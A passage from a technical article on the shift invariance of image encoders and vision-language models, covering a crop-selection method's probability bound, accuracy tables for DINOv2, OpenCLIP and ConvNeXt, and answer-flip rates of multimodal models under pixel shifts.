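The guarantee follows from counting. A 140-pixel crop of a 224-pixel picture can start at 85 positions along each axis, numbered 0 to 84. Moving the picture by up to one pixel either way makes positions from −1 to 85 available in at least one version, which is 87 positions. Only positions 1 to 83 are available in every version, which is 83. If the best of all these crops is equally likely to be anywhere, it lies in the shared area with probability

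(83/87)² = 6,889/7,569 ≈ 91.0%,

and every version of the picture then selects it. For shifts of up to Δ pixels, a picture of side n and a crop of side k, the general bound is

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The count omits the rule against crops at the edge. Including it gives (81/85)², or 90.8%, which makes no practical difference. The size of the shift matters far more, as the bound drops to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

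A larger crop keeps more of the picture but fits inside it in fewer positions. According to Shifman and Weiss, selecting a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture would not reduce accuracy compared with the standard protocol, but the bound for one-pixel shifts would be only (31/35)², or 78%. Their 140-pixel crop covers 39% of the area of the 224-pixel picture. The table gives the accuracy lost by using this crop with the random score, along with the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour changes under the worst one-pixel shift.

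| Network | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, selected crop | Neighbour changes, whole picture | Neighbour changes, selected crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 37.6% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 67.8% | 43.0% | 4.9% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 78.1% | 34.4% | 5.5% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 73.3% | 40.8% | 6.5% |

The failure rates are below the 9% that the bound allows because the network often gives the same answer when the chosen crop changes. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of 1%, which is roughly right for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but both ConvNeXt networks lost about 5 points. The Mexican hat score gave similar stability and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for DINOv2 and 3.6 for OpenCLIP.

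For circular shifts, Shifman and Weiss let the crops wrap around the edges, so every shifted version contains the same set of crops. The choice of crop therefore never changes, and the invariance is exact. DINOv2 kept 83.9% accuracy on the full validation set.

The method works only for whole-pixel shifts, as Shifman and Weiss acknowledge. Noise may be a more serious problem. Two successive photographs of the same scene differ slightly in every pixel, and the random score jumps with small pixel changes because it uses a remainder. A little noise could therefore move the crop to a different part of the picture, changing the input far more than a one-pixel shift does. The Mexican hat score varies smoothly and should be less affected, but noise can still change which crop is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. The tests used exact copies, so they can't show how often noise changes the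 crop.

### Encoders and multimodal models since 2024

The numbers for large encoders date from 2024 and describe models released before then. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no one-pixel crop test of their successors DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The closest result for DINOv3 comes from *INSID3* (2026), which marked a region in one picture and looked for similar patches in another. DINOv3's features matched patches at the same coordinates even when their content was unrelated. Features that carry position in this way must change somewhat when an object moves, but the experiment does not show how much they change over one pixel.

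Researchers have tested newer models that give written answers to questions about pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted pictures circularly by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right and checked whether the answer changed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same shifts to later models. The questions have fixed answers, such as yes or no, or one of four options.

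| Model | Question set | Shifted copies with a changed answer | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NaturalBench | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench, 560 pictures | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | NaturalBench, 560 pictures | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | SEED-Bench | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | SEED-Bench | 9.7% | 22.9% |

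These rates are higher than DINOv2's label-flip rate, but the questions are harder than naming an object, and the models get more of them wrong. Shifts affect counting and reading text most. On SEED-Bench, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of the questions Rosenfeld and colleagues asked in each of these categories, compared with 14% for questions about the overall scene. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini may include changes unrelated to the image, since hosted models can answer identical requests differently even with random sampling switched off. Repeating each question several times with the unshifted image would have measured this.

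The shifts are also circular and several pixels long, and the models resize pictures before processing them. Wani and colleagues note that a 16-pixel shift is a different fraction of the input for different model families. A 4-pixel shift becomes 1.3 pixels when a model shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 336. Rosenfeld and colleagues do show one example with a two-pixel shift, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B changes its answer from yes to no when asked whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies.

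Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 27,944 shifted copies. The shift changed 6.2% of its answers, but accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points because 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. On average, the model's internal representation of its answer moved only about 4% of the distance between the representations for two unrelated pictures. As with the nearest neighbours, a small movement is enough to change the output when two options are nearly tied.

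They also conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones. Their summary figures combine shifts with rotation, rescaling and text written over the picture, and the text has the largest effect. For example, at least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6% of pictures with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 47.6% with the 4-billion-parameter version, but these figures don't isolate the effect of shifts. The comparison also varies model size, whereas Gunasekar's conjecture was about the amount of training data.
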